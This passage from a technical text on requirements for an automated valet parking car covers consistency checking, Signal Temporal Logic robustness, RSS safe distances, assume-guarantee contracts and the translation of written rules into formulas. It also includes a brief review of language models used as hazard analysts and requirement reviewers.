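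Some warnings are false alarms. Bassiliades (2016), in *Ontology-based Requirements Validation*, shows a query that flags two requirements for a memory unit as contradictory. One limits the number of attempts to read the memory, and the other specifies what happens when that limit is exceeded. The second looks more like a fallback for the first than a contradiction of it. A parking team would get the same warning if it limited the car's speed to 2.8 metres per second and also required the car to stop whenever it exceeded that limit, but the team should keep both rules.

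*Semantic Modeling and Analysis of Natural Language System Requirements* (Mokos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2022) evaluates the approach on a space system of modest size and from the users' point of view. It concludes that the approach is applicable in industry, but that its effectiveness depends on existing ontologies for the domain. This is a serious condition for a parking system, because somebody first has to define pedestrians, lanes, bays and brakes and how they relate. Bassiliades counts the need for an ontology engineer as a drawback of the method. Esen and Liao name RFT as a tool that can find missing and contradictory requirements, but they do not report what it found in their own. The idea is still under development elsewhere, for instance at the French company Thales. *Toward an Ontology-Based Framework for Textual System Requirements Extraction and Analysis*, by Mejdoul, Lortal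 and Lamolle, sets out the aims of a similar framework there.

### Reducing sentences to true and false

In *ReSA*, Mahmud, Seceleanu and Ljungkrantz developed a template language specifically for vehicles and tried it on a speed limiter in Volvo trucks. One of the original requirements applies if the limiter is active and the driver presses the pause button or the vehicle leaves its running mode. This wording does not make clear whether the limiter must be active in both cases. If it must be active only in the first, a limiter that was switched off changes its state whenever the truck leaves running mode. ReSA lets the engineer remove the ambiguity with brackets: active AND (pause OR not running).

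The language also distinguishes levels of design, so that a requirement for the whole vehicle cannot refer to a signal inside one component. A lower-level requirement refines a higher-level one if the first implies the second. For example, "brake for pedestrians and animals" refines "brake for pedestrians" because any car that follows the longer rule also follows the shorter one.

To check consistency, Mahmud and colleagues replace each condition and action with a letter that can be true or false. "If A, then B" becomes "not A, or B". A solver then checks whether all the requirements can be true at once. The three speed-limiter requirements they translated were consistent. The complete system has 244 requirements, which they left for future work.

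This check is easy to automate but weak for rules of the form "if A, then B". The solver can satisfy any number of these rules by making every condition false, unless the conditions together cover every case. For example, "if a pedestrian is too close, brake" and "if a pedestrian is too close, do not brake" pass the check because both hold when no pedestrian is too close. To find the conflict, the team has to add the condition as a fact and run the solver again. It should repeat this for every condition and every combination of conditions that can occur together.

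### Two readings of "at least −7"

The parking tables contain a possible conflict that is harder to find. ODD-06 gives the acceleration range as (−7, 2). If the team treats this range as a requirement on the car, it can contradict UC-AVP-05, depending on whether the round brackets exclude the end points and what "at least −7" means.

Most engineers would read "at least −7" as braking at 7 or harder, which means an acceleration of −7 or below, but mathematically it means −7 or above. The table shows which accelerations remain when a pedestrian is too close.

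| Reading of UC-AVP-05 | Range excludes −7 and 2 | Range includes −7 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −7 or below (brake hard) | None | Exactly −7 |
| −7 or above (literal) | Anything between −7 and 2 | Anything from −7 to 2 |

None of the four results is usable. In the top row, the car either has no permitted acceleration or has to brake at exactly −7 metres per second squared, which no real brake can do. In the bottom row, it may speed up towards the pedestrian. A better version would require the car to decelerate at 7 metres per second squared or more within 0.2 seconds of the command and to keep doing so until it stops. It would also lower the limit of the range, for example to −9.

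ReSA's consistency check would miss this conflict because it turns "acceleration is −7 or below" and "acceleration is above −7" into two unrelated propositions, which can both be true. A query that compares quantities for the same subject would probably miss it too, because UC-AVP-05 is about the brake and ODD-06 is about the vehicle. An SMT solver can reason about numbers, so it finds the conflict if somebody has chosen a reading of "at least", written both sentences about the same variable, and added the fact that a pedestrian is too close.

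UC-AVP-06 uses "should" for the limit of T seconds on computation time, while the other five requirements use "shall". Mokos and Katsaros quote a guideline from a space project that a requirement must contain "shall" or, exceptionally, an equivalent. "Should" commonly marks a recommendation, so a supplier could argue that exceeding T seconds breaks no requirement. A template with a fixed "shall" prevents this.

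### Why a program can check consistency but not completeness

Consistency depends only on the requirements. Once they are in a suitable logic, a program can determine whether any behaviour satisfies all of them. However, that behaviour may depend on things the car does not control. The safety goal, for example, is consistent because pedestrians might always stay away from the car. Mokos and Katsaros therefore also want requirements to be realisable, meaning that some system can satisfy them. For the parking car, this has to hold whatever the people around it do. The safety goal is not realisable if someone can step out 1 metre in front of the car when it is driving at full speed, so the team has to slow the car down or state an assumption about pedestrians.

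Completeness also depends on the world. A program can check it against a list. If the ontology gives the brake the states "ready", "applied" and "failed", a query can report that no requirement covers "failed". Bassiliades shows such a case, in which a spacecraft subsystem has three states and the requirements don't specify its behavior in one of them. With a model of the car, the garage and the pedestrians, a program could also check whether the requirements together imply the safety goal. But if neither the list nor the model contains dogs, no query will report that a requirement about dogs is missing. The six parking requirements also don't require the car to reach a bay, so a car that never leaves the drop-off zone meets all of them.

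Hazard analysis helps because it starts from possible harm rather than from the existing text. Schönemann's goals include disabling the parking function while people are in the car and stopping the service in a fire. Neither follows logically from UC-AVP-01 to UC-AVP-06. His fault tree makes the team less likely to overlook a cause, but he notes that it does not suit every goal. Corrupted messages between the garage and the car, for instance, do not fit the division into sensing, planning and acting. The list still includes only what the analysts thought of, so a team has to reopen it when a test or a drive reveals something new.

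### Language models as analysts and reviewers

Language models could help engineers think of more hazards, since their training data covers far more accidents than any one team has read about. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far of language models on automotive hazard analysis. It collected 3,000 hazard analyses from industrial projects, all about a car that produces unintended drive force, and gave nine models the same task as the engineers. The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly and often described plausible hazards. However, on a scale from 0 to 1, none scored above 0.2 for matching the engineers' chain of causes in the given scenario, and the best score for safety goals was 0.56.

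The models did worse at rating the risk. Wu and colleagues scored this with macro-F1, which penalises both missed and wrong assignments and gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. The best model reached 0.26 out of 1 for the ASIL, whereas two human reviewers had agreed on about 90% of the annotations before a senior engineer settled the rest. Asking the models to write out their reasoning made the most dangerous error more common, raising the share of hazards at levels A to C that they rated as QM from 15% to 41%.

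Controllability was a major source of error, but this matters less for valet parking because, with no driver on board, the rating is C3 in most cases and engineers can set it in advance. An expert would still need to check severity and exposure, because a one-step error in either changes the ASIL by one level. The results also apply to models such as GPT-5.5, which stronger models have since surpassed.

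Language models seem more useful for finding contradictions when they follow a stricter procedure. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) describes SAT-LLM, which combines a language model with a solver. SAT-LLM found about 80% of the conflicts in its test with no false alarms, and did better than ChatGPT alone. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar benefit, although it examines rules for AI assistants rather than cars. Asking a model directly for contradictions produced 16 candidates, none of them real. The paper's own method has the model look for a concrete situation in which two rules both apply, then check whether any behaviour could satisfy both. It produced 13 candidates, of which 5 were real. This resembles the remedy for hidden conflicts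 between if-then rules, in which the team assumes that the pedestrian is too close before running the solver.

A language model can also help people repair conflicts that a tool has found. In a small user study in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025), participants with a model's help resolved all four rules in each of two tasks, while those working by hand had resolved two of four when time ran out. *TVR* (2025) applies a language model to a related problem in the car industry, checking and restoring the links between stakeholder requirements and the system requirements that engineers derive from them.

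Reading requirements with a chatbot had the opposite effect in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 34 students looked for flaws such as vague pronouns and contradictory numbers in the requirements for two video games, once with ChatGPT and once without. They were less accurate with ChatGPT and no faster. Most did better in the second session, but those who had started with ChatGPT improved less. The participants were beginners and the models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) were old by 2026, so experienced safety engineers with current tools may fare better. Even so, a parking team that trains new reviewers would do well to have them inspect the requirements on their own before they see a model's list.

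## Signal Temporal Logic and the degree of violation

A program cannot check a recorded drive against a requirement written in natural language, even a consistent one, so the requirement must be expressed formally. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) does this with formulas that state how signals such as speed and distance must behave over time. Evaluating a formula on a trace gives either true or false, or a number that measures by how much the trace satisfies or violates the formula.

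### Operators and their meaning

Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced STL in 2004. The simplest formulas compare a signal with a number, for example v ≤ 2.8 for a car's speed in metres per second. As Maler and Ničković explain in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, these comparisons and a few connectives are enough to build all the others:

φ ::= x ~ c | ¬φ | φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | φ₁ S[a,b] φ₂

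The vertical bars separate the permitted forms, x is a signal, c is a number, and ~ stands for <, ≤, =, ≥ or >. A yes-or-no signal such as "the lane is clear" can take the place of a comparison. Every formula is true or false at each moment t of the trace:

- x ~ c is true if the value of x at time t meets the comparison.
- ¬φ ("not") is true if φ is false, and φ₁ ∨ φ₂ ("or") is true if at least one part is.
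- φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ ("until") is true if φ₂ holds at some moment between a and b seconds after t, and φ₁ holds up to that moment.
- φ₁ S[a,b] φ₂ ("since") is true if φ₂ held at some moment between a and b seconds before t, and φ₁ has held since then.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at time zero. "And" (∧), "if … then" (→) and four of the temporal operators in the table are abbreviations. An operator without an interval covers the remaining trace or, for past operators, the trace so far.

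| Operator | Example | Meaning of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Always (G) | G(v ≤ 2.8) | The car never exceeds 2.8 m/s |
| Eventually (F) | F[0,120] parked | The car is in its bay within two minutes |
| Until (U) | stopped U[0,30] clear | The car stands still until the lane is clear, which happens within 30 seconds |
| Historically (H) | H[0,2] clear | The lane has been clear for the last 2 seconds |
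| Once (O) | O[0,5] person | The detector reported a person at some moment in the last 5 seconds |
| Since (S) | stopped S[0,60] door | A door opened within the last minute, and the car has stood still since |

The parking system's emergency brake requirement, UC-AVP-05, can now become a formula. Let d be the distance in metres to the nearest pedestrian in the car's path, ttc the time to collision in seconds and a the car's acceleration. With 5 metres and 2 seconds as illustrative thresholds, the rule is

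G((d ≤ 5 ∧ ttc ≤ 2) → F[0,0.5](a ≤ −7)).

Whenever a pedestrian is too close in both distance and time, the car must reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared within the next half second. A new half second starts at every such moment, because the condition inside "always" is checked at each moment and its time window is measured from there.

The formula defines what "at least −7" means, but it allows intermittent braking. "Eventually" requires only a single moment, so a car that brakes fully for an instant every half second complies. Replacing a ≤ −7 with (a ≤ −7) U (v ≤ 0.05) prevents this, because the car must then keep braking until it has practically stopped. Such mistakes are easy to overlook. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret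 STL, although they add that in practice experts write the formulas or derive them from data.

The "until" example in the table is false if a pedestrian stands in the lane for a full minute, even though the car waited correctly. Adding "∨ G[0,30] stopped" fixes this. Definitions of "until" also differ on whether the first part must still hold when the second becomes true. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler require it in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (2013), but Maler and Ničković do not. Suppose one sample shows the car braking at 7 metres per second squared and the next shows it at rest with zero acceleration. The improved braking rule, evaluated on the samples alone, fails under the first definition and passes under the second. A team therefore has to record which definition its tool uses.

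The past operators are useful for a monitor in a moving car, which has no access to future values. The braking rule can be rewritten to look back: if a pedestrian was too close exactly half a second ago, the car has braked fully at some moment since. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a general procedure for such rewriting in a richer logic. Rewriting the rule does not make the verdict arrive sooner. A car at 2.5 metres per second travels 1.25 metres in that half second if it fails to brake, so a monitor that has to prevent collisions needs an earlier warning sign.

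STL builds on older temporal logics. Linear temporal logic (LTL), common in software verification, describes sequences of separate states. It can require braking to follow at some later step, but it has no explicit time limits. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) names continuous signals and time limits as the two things STL adds to LTL. Metric temporal logic (MTL) already had time limits. In an example from *On MITL and alternating timed automata* (2013), every event p must be followed by an event q 1 to 2 time units later. But p and q can only be true or false, so a condition such as "too close" has to be defined outside the logic. STL includes the numerical comparison in the formula, which makes it possible to measure how narrowly a car passed or failed.

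### Robustness

The true-or-false verdict treats a car that brakes at 6.9 metres per second squared like one that never brakes. Robustness, written ρ, distinguishes them. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, developed the idea for MTL, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, did so for STL. The calculation starts with the comparisons and works outwards through the formula:

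| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| x ≤ c | c − x(t) |
| x ≥ c | x(t) − c |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | The smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | The larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ → ψ | The larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| G[a,b] φ | The minimum of ρ(φ) from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | The maximum of ρ(φ) from t + a to t + b |

"And" and "always" take the minimum because every part has to hold, so the result is the value of the part closest to failing. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one success is enough. For "until", the program considers each possible end moment and takes the minimum of ρ(ψ) at that moment and ρ(φ) at all moments before it. It then takes the maximum of these values over all end moments. The past operators work the same way, but backward in time.

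Donzé and colleagues state that a trace satisfies the formula if this number is positive and violates it if the number is negative. They also state that the value gives a safety margin: if a trace satisfies a formula with robustness 0.3, every trace whose signals differ from it by less than 0.3 at each moment also satisfies the formula. The same holds for violations. A value of zero does not show whether the trace satisfies the formula, since x ≤ c and x < c both have robustness zero when x equals c, although only the first is true. Their algorithm is efficient, because its running time grows in proportion to the number of samples.

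### The braking rule on four samples

The next table evaluates the original braking rule on an illustrative trace sampled every half second. The numbers are chosen to make hand calculation easy and are not physically realistic, since a real car braking this hard would have stopped before the last sample.

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d (m) | 6 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 3 |
| ttc (s) | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
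| a (m/s²) | 0 | 0 | −6.5 | −7.2 |
| d ≤ 5, as 5 − d | −1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| ttc ≤ 2, as 2 − ttc | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both (smaller value) | −1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| a ≤ −7, as −7 − a | −7 | −7 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Braking within 0.5 s (larger of this sample and the next) | −7 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| If both, then braking | 1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Each value in the last row is the larger of the braking value and the "both" value with its sign reversed. At 0.5 seconds these are −0.5 and −0.1, so the result is −0.1. "Always" takes the minimum of the last row, so the robustness of the whole rule is −0.1.

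The robustness is correctly negative. At 0.5 seconds the time to collision with the pedestrian was 0.1 seconds under its threshold, and by 1 second the car's braking had reached only 6.5 metres per second squared instead of 7. The size of the violation comes from the time to collision, not from the braking shortfall of 0.5. An if-then rule can be satisfied either by meeting its demand or by never triggering it, and robustness measures whichever change is numerically smaller. Here, another tenth of a second to the pedestrian would have kept the rule from applying at that moment.

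The result also depends on how the signal is interpolated between samples, since a rule can hold at every sample and still fail between two of them. Donzé and colleagues join the samples with straight lines. With this method, the robustness falls to about −0.25 at 0.68 seconds, because the time to collision keeps shrinking until the braking is strong enough to stop the decrease.

Ending the recording too early can also affect the result. If this trace had stopped at 0.5 seconds, a program that cuts the window off at the last sample would have found no braking and reported a violation, although the car still had half a second left to comply. After the last event of interest, the run should therefore continue for at least the length of the longest window.

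### Mixed units, scaling and masking

The value of −0.1 is in seconds only because the numbers for distance and braking happened to be larger. The table repeats the calculation for the same drive in different units, at the decisive moment, 0.5 seconds. Braking stays in metres per second squared except in the last row, where each margin is a fraction of its threshold.

| Units | Distance | Time to collision | Braking | Robustness of the rule |
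|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metres and seconds | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1, from time to collision |
| Metres and milliseconds | 0.2 | 100 | −0.5 | −0.2, from distance |
| Centimetres and milliseconds | 20 | 100 | −0.5 | −0.5, from braking |
| Fractions of the thresholds | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.07 | −0.04, from distance |

The verdict is "violated" in all four rows, but each of the three signals determines the score at least once. Chalupa and colleagues note that a value that mixes physical units has no direct physical meaning, and that standard STL robustness has the same limitation. They recommend dividing signals and thresholds by known operating limits. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides each comparison by a typical value for its quantity, which preserves the sign.

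Scaling makes robustness values comparable, but *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) notes that it can reverse the ranking of two drives. Suppose a car must stay at least 0.5 metres from people and drive at no more than 2.8 metres per second. One car passes a pedestrian at 0.4 metres, and another keeps its distance but drives at 3.0 metres per second. Their robustness values are −0.1 and −0.2, so the speeding car looks worse. Dividing each value by its threshold gives −0.2 and −0.07, so the close pass looks worse. Choosing the scales therefore means deciding how much speeding is as bad as a given loss of distance, and the team should make that decision openly.

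Masking is a related problem, in which one signal hides changes in another. In the four-sample trace, the car braked at 6.5 metres per second squared at 1 second. If it had not braked at that sample and the other values had stayed the same, the score would still be −0.1. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) describes the effect for a rule that a car must drive faster than 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The engine's margin can run into the thousands while the speed's margin stays in the tens, so the larger number hides changes in the smaller one. This matters most when a program uses robustness to search for failures, because the program cannot detect that a hidden signal is getting worse.

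Scaling does not remove masking, because a minimum or maximum still returns only one of its inputs. A test report should therefore list each comparison's margin next to the overall score. In the example, the report would show that the brakes missed their target by 0.5 metres per second squared, which an engineer needs to know to repair them.

Lateness is another way to measure a violation. With linear interpolation between the samples, both conditions become true at 0.42 seconds, so the car should reach full braking by 0.92 seconds. It does so at 1.36 seconds, about 0.44 seconds late. Measures of time robustness are based on such time shifts. Halder and colleagues found few motion planners that use these measures, and propose one that combines the size of a violation with its timing. For a brake, the delay is often easier to interpret than a combined score, because multiplying it by the speed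 gives a distance. At 2.5 metres per second, a delay of 0.44 seconds corresponds to 1.1 metres.

### A safe distance between two cars

The thresholds of 5 metres and 2 seconds were arbitrary. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* introduced in 2017, calculates a threshold from the speeds and braking abilities of two cars. It assumes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car first accelerates during its reaction time τ and then brakes only at a guaranteed minimum rate. The rear car avoids a collision if the gap is at least

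d_safe = v_r τ + a_acc τ²/2 + (v_r + a_acc τ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a_acc is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b_min is its minimum braking and b_max is the front car's maximum braking. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while reacting, the third gives its braking distance and the last gives the front car's braking distance.

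Suppose both cars drive at 10 metres per second, the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2, the minimum braking 4 and the maximum braking 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 5.25 metres while reacting and reaches 11 metres per second. It then needs 15.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 6.25. The safe distance is 5.25 + 15.1 − 6.25, or about 14.1 metres. If the rear car could guarantee braking at 8 instead of 4, the safe distance would be 6.6 metres. With the original values but both cars driving at 2.5 metres per second in a car park, it is 2.6 metres.

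In STL, with braking as negative acceleration, the central rule becomes

G(d < d_safe → −8 ≤ a_r ≤ −4),

where a_r is the rear car's acceleration. This is the form that Molin and colleagues use, together with conditions that neither car reverses and that both stay within their acceleration limits.

Two details of this form can cause errors. The braking values are negative in the formula's range but have to be positive in the equation for d_safe. A programmer who put −4 and −8 into the equation would get a safe distance of −3.6 metres, and the rule would never apply. The formula also demands braking at the very moment when the gap becomes too small, although d_safe allows half a second to react. A car that uses this half second is safe by the calculation but violates the formula. A past operator removes the conflict:

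G(H[0,0.5](d < d_safe) → −8 ≤ a_r ≤ −4).

Now the rear car has to brake only once the gap has been too small for half a second.

### Contracts between the car and other people

The RSS distance protects the rear car only if the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared or less. If the front car hits a wall and stops almost instantly, the rear car needs 20.4 metres. No following distance short enough for normal traffic covers everything another driver might do, so the safety claim has to include an assumption about that driver. The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 describes a minimum set of such assumptions for the safety models of automated vehicles, including one about how hard other vehicles brake.

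An assume-guarantee contract makes the dependence explicit. It consists of an assumption φ about other road users and a guarantee ψ that the system gives in return. The classical form is

Gφ → Gψ,

which means that if the others always keep to the assumption, the car always keeps its guarantee. Logicians often write G as a box, so this is the same as □φ → □ψ. The weakness of this form is that a single breach of the assumption, at any time, excuses every failure in the whole drive. If the ego vehicle runs into a car at 10 seconds and another driver brakes too hard at 60 seconds, the contract still counts as satisfied.

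Molin and colleagues propose a refined form that looks back over the last T seconds:

G(H[0,T] φ → ψ).

At each moment, the car must keep its guarantee if the others have kept to the assumption throughout the preceding T seconds. Their misbehaviour can therefore excuse only a failure that occurs at the same time or within the next T seconds.

They show the difference with two simulated highway drives in which the ego vehicle follows another car. The assumption is that the front car never brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared, and the guarantee is that the ego vehicle follows the RSS rule. Both drives violate the assumption and the guarantee. In the first, the front car brakes abruptly and the RSS violation follows, so the contract is satisfied in both its classical and refined forms. In the second, the ego vehicle breaks the RSS rule before the front car brakes, so the contract is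 satisfied in its classical form but violated in its refined form. A team that discards all runs with a broken assumption would discard the second drive, even though it contains a real fault.

The choice of T determines how long after a breach of the assumption the ego vehicle's failures are excused. Suppose the front car brakes too hard from 10 to 11 seconds and the ego vehicle runs into it at 12.5 seconds. If T is 1 second, the ego vehicle is at fault under the contract, because the front car met the assumption for the last second before the crash. If T is 2 seconds, the breach excuses the crash. If T is a minute, the breach also excuses unrelated failures long afterwards. The refined form checks only the order of events and the time between them, so the team still has to investigate whether the hard braking caused the crash.

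The assumption also needs to be justified. A braking limit of 2 metres per second squared works for a demonstration, but drivers often brake harder than that in an emergency, so a manufacturer that adopted it would excuse its car in many of the situations where following distance matters most. Similarly, a parking contract that assumes pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second would still be satisfied if the car hit a child who ran out at 3 metres per second.

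A contract's robustness score can rise when its assumption is violated. The classical contract is an if-then formula, so its score is at least the margin by which the assumption fails. If the contract assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 2 metres per second squared and the car brakes at 6, the contract scores at least +4, however the ego vehicle responds. Harder braking by the front car raises this minimum further. Testers should therefore evaluate the assumption and the guarantee separately as well as together.

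### Passing without being tested

Contracts are one case of vacuous satisfaction, in which an if-then formula is true because its condition never occurs. The braking rule, for example, passes on every drive without pedestrians. If the nearest person is always 30 metres away, with a time to collision of 12 seconds, the rule has a robustness of 25. If the car meets a pedestrian and brakes correctly at 7.2 metres per second squared, the robustness is at most 0.2. Ranking by robustness alone therefore places the drive that never tested the braking far above the one that did.

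Testers can address this by checking a second formula, F(d ≤ 5 ∧ ttc ≤ 2), which is true if the danger arose at least once. A run in which it is false provides no evidence about the brake, but the car may simply have been cautious. Testers should therefore count such runs separately from passes and failures.

Empty time windows have a similar effect. Zeng and colleagues treat "always" as true and "eventually" as false when the window contains no part of the trace. A requirement that the lights stay on from 10 to 20 seconds after departure would therefore pass on any recording shorter than 10 seconds.

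### Exactly zero

The parking system's safety goal permits contact with a pedestrian only when the car's speed is zero. STL allows equality, so G(d > 0 ∨ v = 0) is a valid formula with a clear true-or-false meaning. But the robustness of v = 0 is the smaller of the margins for v ≤ 0 and v ≥ 0, which is −|v| and therefore never positive. When somebody walks into a stationary car, both halves of the formula have robustness zero, which doesn't show whether the formula is satisfied.

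The goal already needs a small tolerance because of sensor error, and that tolerance also solves this problem. With |v| ≤ 0.05 in place of v = 0, the stationary car scores 0.05. The team has to justify the tolerance, since the formula now permits contact at up to 5 centimetres per second. It should also keep the tolerance well above the sensor's error, or a few noisy readings will still turn a correct stop into a violation.

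### Requirements on what the car perceives

STL works on a fixed list of signals, each with one value at every moment. An object detector's output does not fit this format, because the number of objects changes and each one has an identity, a class and a region of the image. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* that STL cannot directly express requirements on perception. They cite the fatal crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which the car's sensors detected the pedestrian but the software kept changing its classification of her and so could not predict her path.

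Their first example requirement addresses this failure. The system must assign a class to every new object within 1 second and keep that class until the object disappears. They checked the requirement on a neural detector's output for a few frames from KITTI, a public driving dataset. The detector labelled an object a cyclist in two frames and a pedestrian in the third, which violates the requirement. A weaker version could require the correct class in at least four frames out of five.

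Hekmatnejad and colleagues developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) for writing such rules. Its formulas can refer to "every object" or "some object" in a frame, mark a particular moment for later comparison, and express whether regions overlap. A formula can require, for instance, that every three-dimensional box around an object contains at least one lidar point, or that objects do not jump across the scene between frames. Some of these checks need no record of the true positions, so they can reveal inconsistent labels in existing datasets. Checking arbitrary formulas can take too long, so the tool handles only restricted kinds, which it can evaluate in polynomial time after the drive.

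In the concrete parking scenario, the brakes have to act within about 1.2 seconds of the second pedestrian's first step. A detector that takes the full second to choose a class leaves 0.2 seconds for everything else, unless the emergency brake also reacts to unclassified objects. The phrase "until the object disappears" further weakens the requirement, because if the second pedestrian briefly vanishes behind the first, the detector may treat him as a new object and get another second. A detector that labels him a pillar throughout also fully meets the requirement. Consistency checks can complement, but not replace, a comparison with the true positions, which a simulator can supply.

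STL also can't store a value for later. After swerving around a shopping trolley, a car might have to return to whatever lateral position it had before the swerve. The logic that Chalupa and colleagues study has variables for this. With plain STL, a team can write a small program that calculates the offset from the old position, then apply an ordinary formula to the result. The same method works for perception if the program calculates, for example, the largest position error among all nearby pedestrians. The program then contains part of the requirement, so reviewers have to check it as carefully as the formula.

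### Traffic rules, exceptions and open terms

Traffic law was written for people, who can interpret a phrase such as "sufficient distance". *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys attempts to turn such rules into logic. One group worked with legal experts on German motorway rules, drawing on court decisions and the German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour.

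The rule of thumb and RSS can differ considerably. At 36 km/h, the speed in the RSS example, the rule of thumb requires 18 metres and RSS requires 14.1. At 108 km/h, the rule of thumb requires 54 metres, while RSS with the same settings requires about 79. A car following at 16 metres at the lower speed therefore satisfies only RSS, and a car following at 60 metres at the higher speed satisfies only the rule of thumb. Both formulas are precise, so precision cannot determine which one matches the legal meaning of "sufficient".

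Other researchers have taken their thresholds from behaviour or enforcement. Manas and colleagues describe one project that analysed hundreds of lane changes to find how far sideways a car typically moves before it interferes with others, and another that allows 5% above the speed limit to match police enforcement. Human behaviour shows what other drivers expect, but it also includes bad habits, so a threshold based on it needs approval from someone who can answer for the legal risk.

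Exceptions are easier to formalise if they are known in advance. "Do not cross a solid line" is G ¬cross. An exception for a stalled vehicle turns it into

G(cross → (blocked ∧ clear)),

which permits crossing only when a stalled vehicle blocks the lane and the oncoming lane is clear. Manas and Paschke, in work that the survey describes, keep the base rule and its exceptions in separate layers. A monitor can then record that the car broke the base rule and that an exception justified it, which is useful after an accident. However, the exception in their example requires the driver to pass "with caution", and this phrase again needs a number, such as a maximum speed.

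No list of exceptions covers every conflict between rules, so rulebooks resolve the rest by ranking the rules. For example, avoiding a collision comes before staying in the lane. Halder and colleagues apply a strict ranking to a car that meets a broken-down vehicle. Their planner compares possible paths by the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie. It prefers a path that passes without a collision and returns to the lane over one that makes slightly more progress but stays out of the lane. Because the planner compares paths one rule at a time, nobody has to convert metres of lane departure into seconds of delay. Mixed units remain a problem within each rule, and people still have to justify the ranking.

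Terms such as "reasonably foreseeable", which the UN and EU rules apply to collisions, are the hardest to formalise because they leave the judgement to a court after the event. A program cannot evaluate such a term until somebody replaces it with a measurable condition, and a court may later disagree with that condition. The team should therefore store the source and reason for each threshold next to the formula. If a threshold changes, the program can re-evaluate the stored traces without new simulations, and the team can see which earlier passes have become failures.

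## Turning written requirements into formulas

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) distinguishes between what an engineer intends, the requirement the engineer writes and the formula a translator makes from it. Meaning can be lost between the intention and the written requirement, or between the requirement and the formula. A better translator helps only with the second loss, because it cannot recover a time limit that the engineer never wrote down.

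*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides defects in written requirements into vagueness and ambiguity. A vague requirement lacks something the formula needs, such as a number, a time limit or a logical connection. An ambiguous one has at least two plausible readings. The table adds the most common translation errors, with illustrative parking examples.

| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
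| Vagueness | "Brake promptly for pedestrians" | The translator has to invent a time limit |
| Ambiguity | "Within 30 seconds, if the lane is clear, move off" | The 30 seconds may start now or when the lane clears |
| Wrong operator | "Keep the doors locked for 60 seconds" becomes F[0,60] locked | One locked moment is enough |
| Wrong time anchor | "Whenever the lane clears, move off within 5 seconds" becomes G[0,5](clear → moving) | The rule covers only the first 5 seconds of the drive |
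| Wrong unit | "At most 10 km/h" becomes v ≤ 10, with v in metres per second | The car may drive at 36 km/h |
| Wrong signal | "Distance to a pedestrian" becomes distance to the nearest object | The car brakes for pillars |

Even published requirements are often unclear or incomplete. *DeepSTL* (He, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) collected 130 requirements published with their STL formulas in scientific papers and industrial documents, and rated 46 of them as clear. Another 43 needed an expert's background knowledge, and 41 lacked key information that a reader had to find in a figure, a table or another document.

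### Structured English

FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, restricts the sentence so that nobody has to guess the formula. The engineer fills in fields for the scope, the condition, the component, the timing and the response, and each combination of fields has a fixed meaning in temporal logic. The emergency brake rule could look like this:

```
Whenever danger the emergency_brake shall
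within 500 milliseconds satisfy braking >= 7
```

The requirement monitor RFT has templates similar to FRET's, but it uses them to answer queries about gaps and contradictions, whereas FRET produces a formula. FRET's logic counts time in discrete steps, so a team that works in STL also has to set the length of a step.

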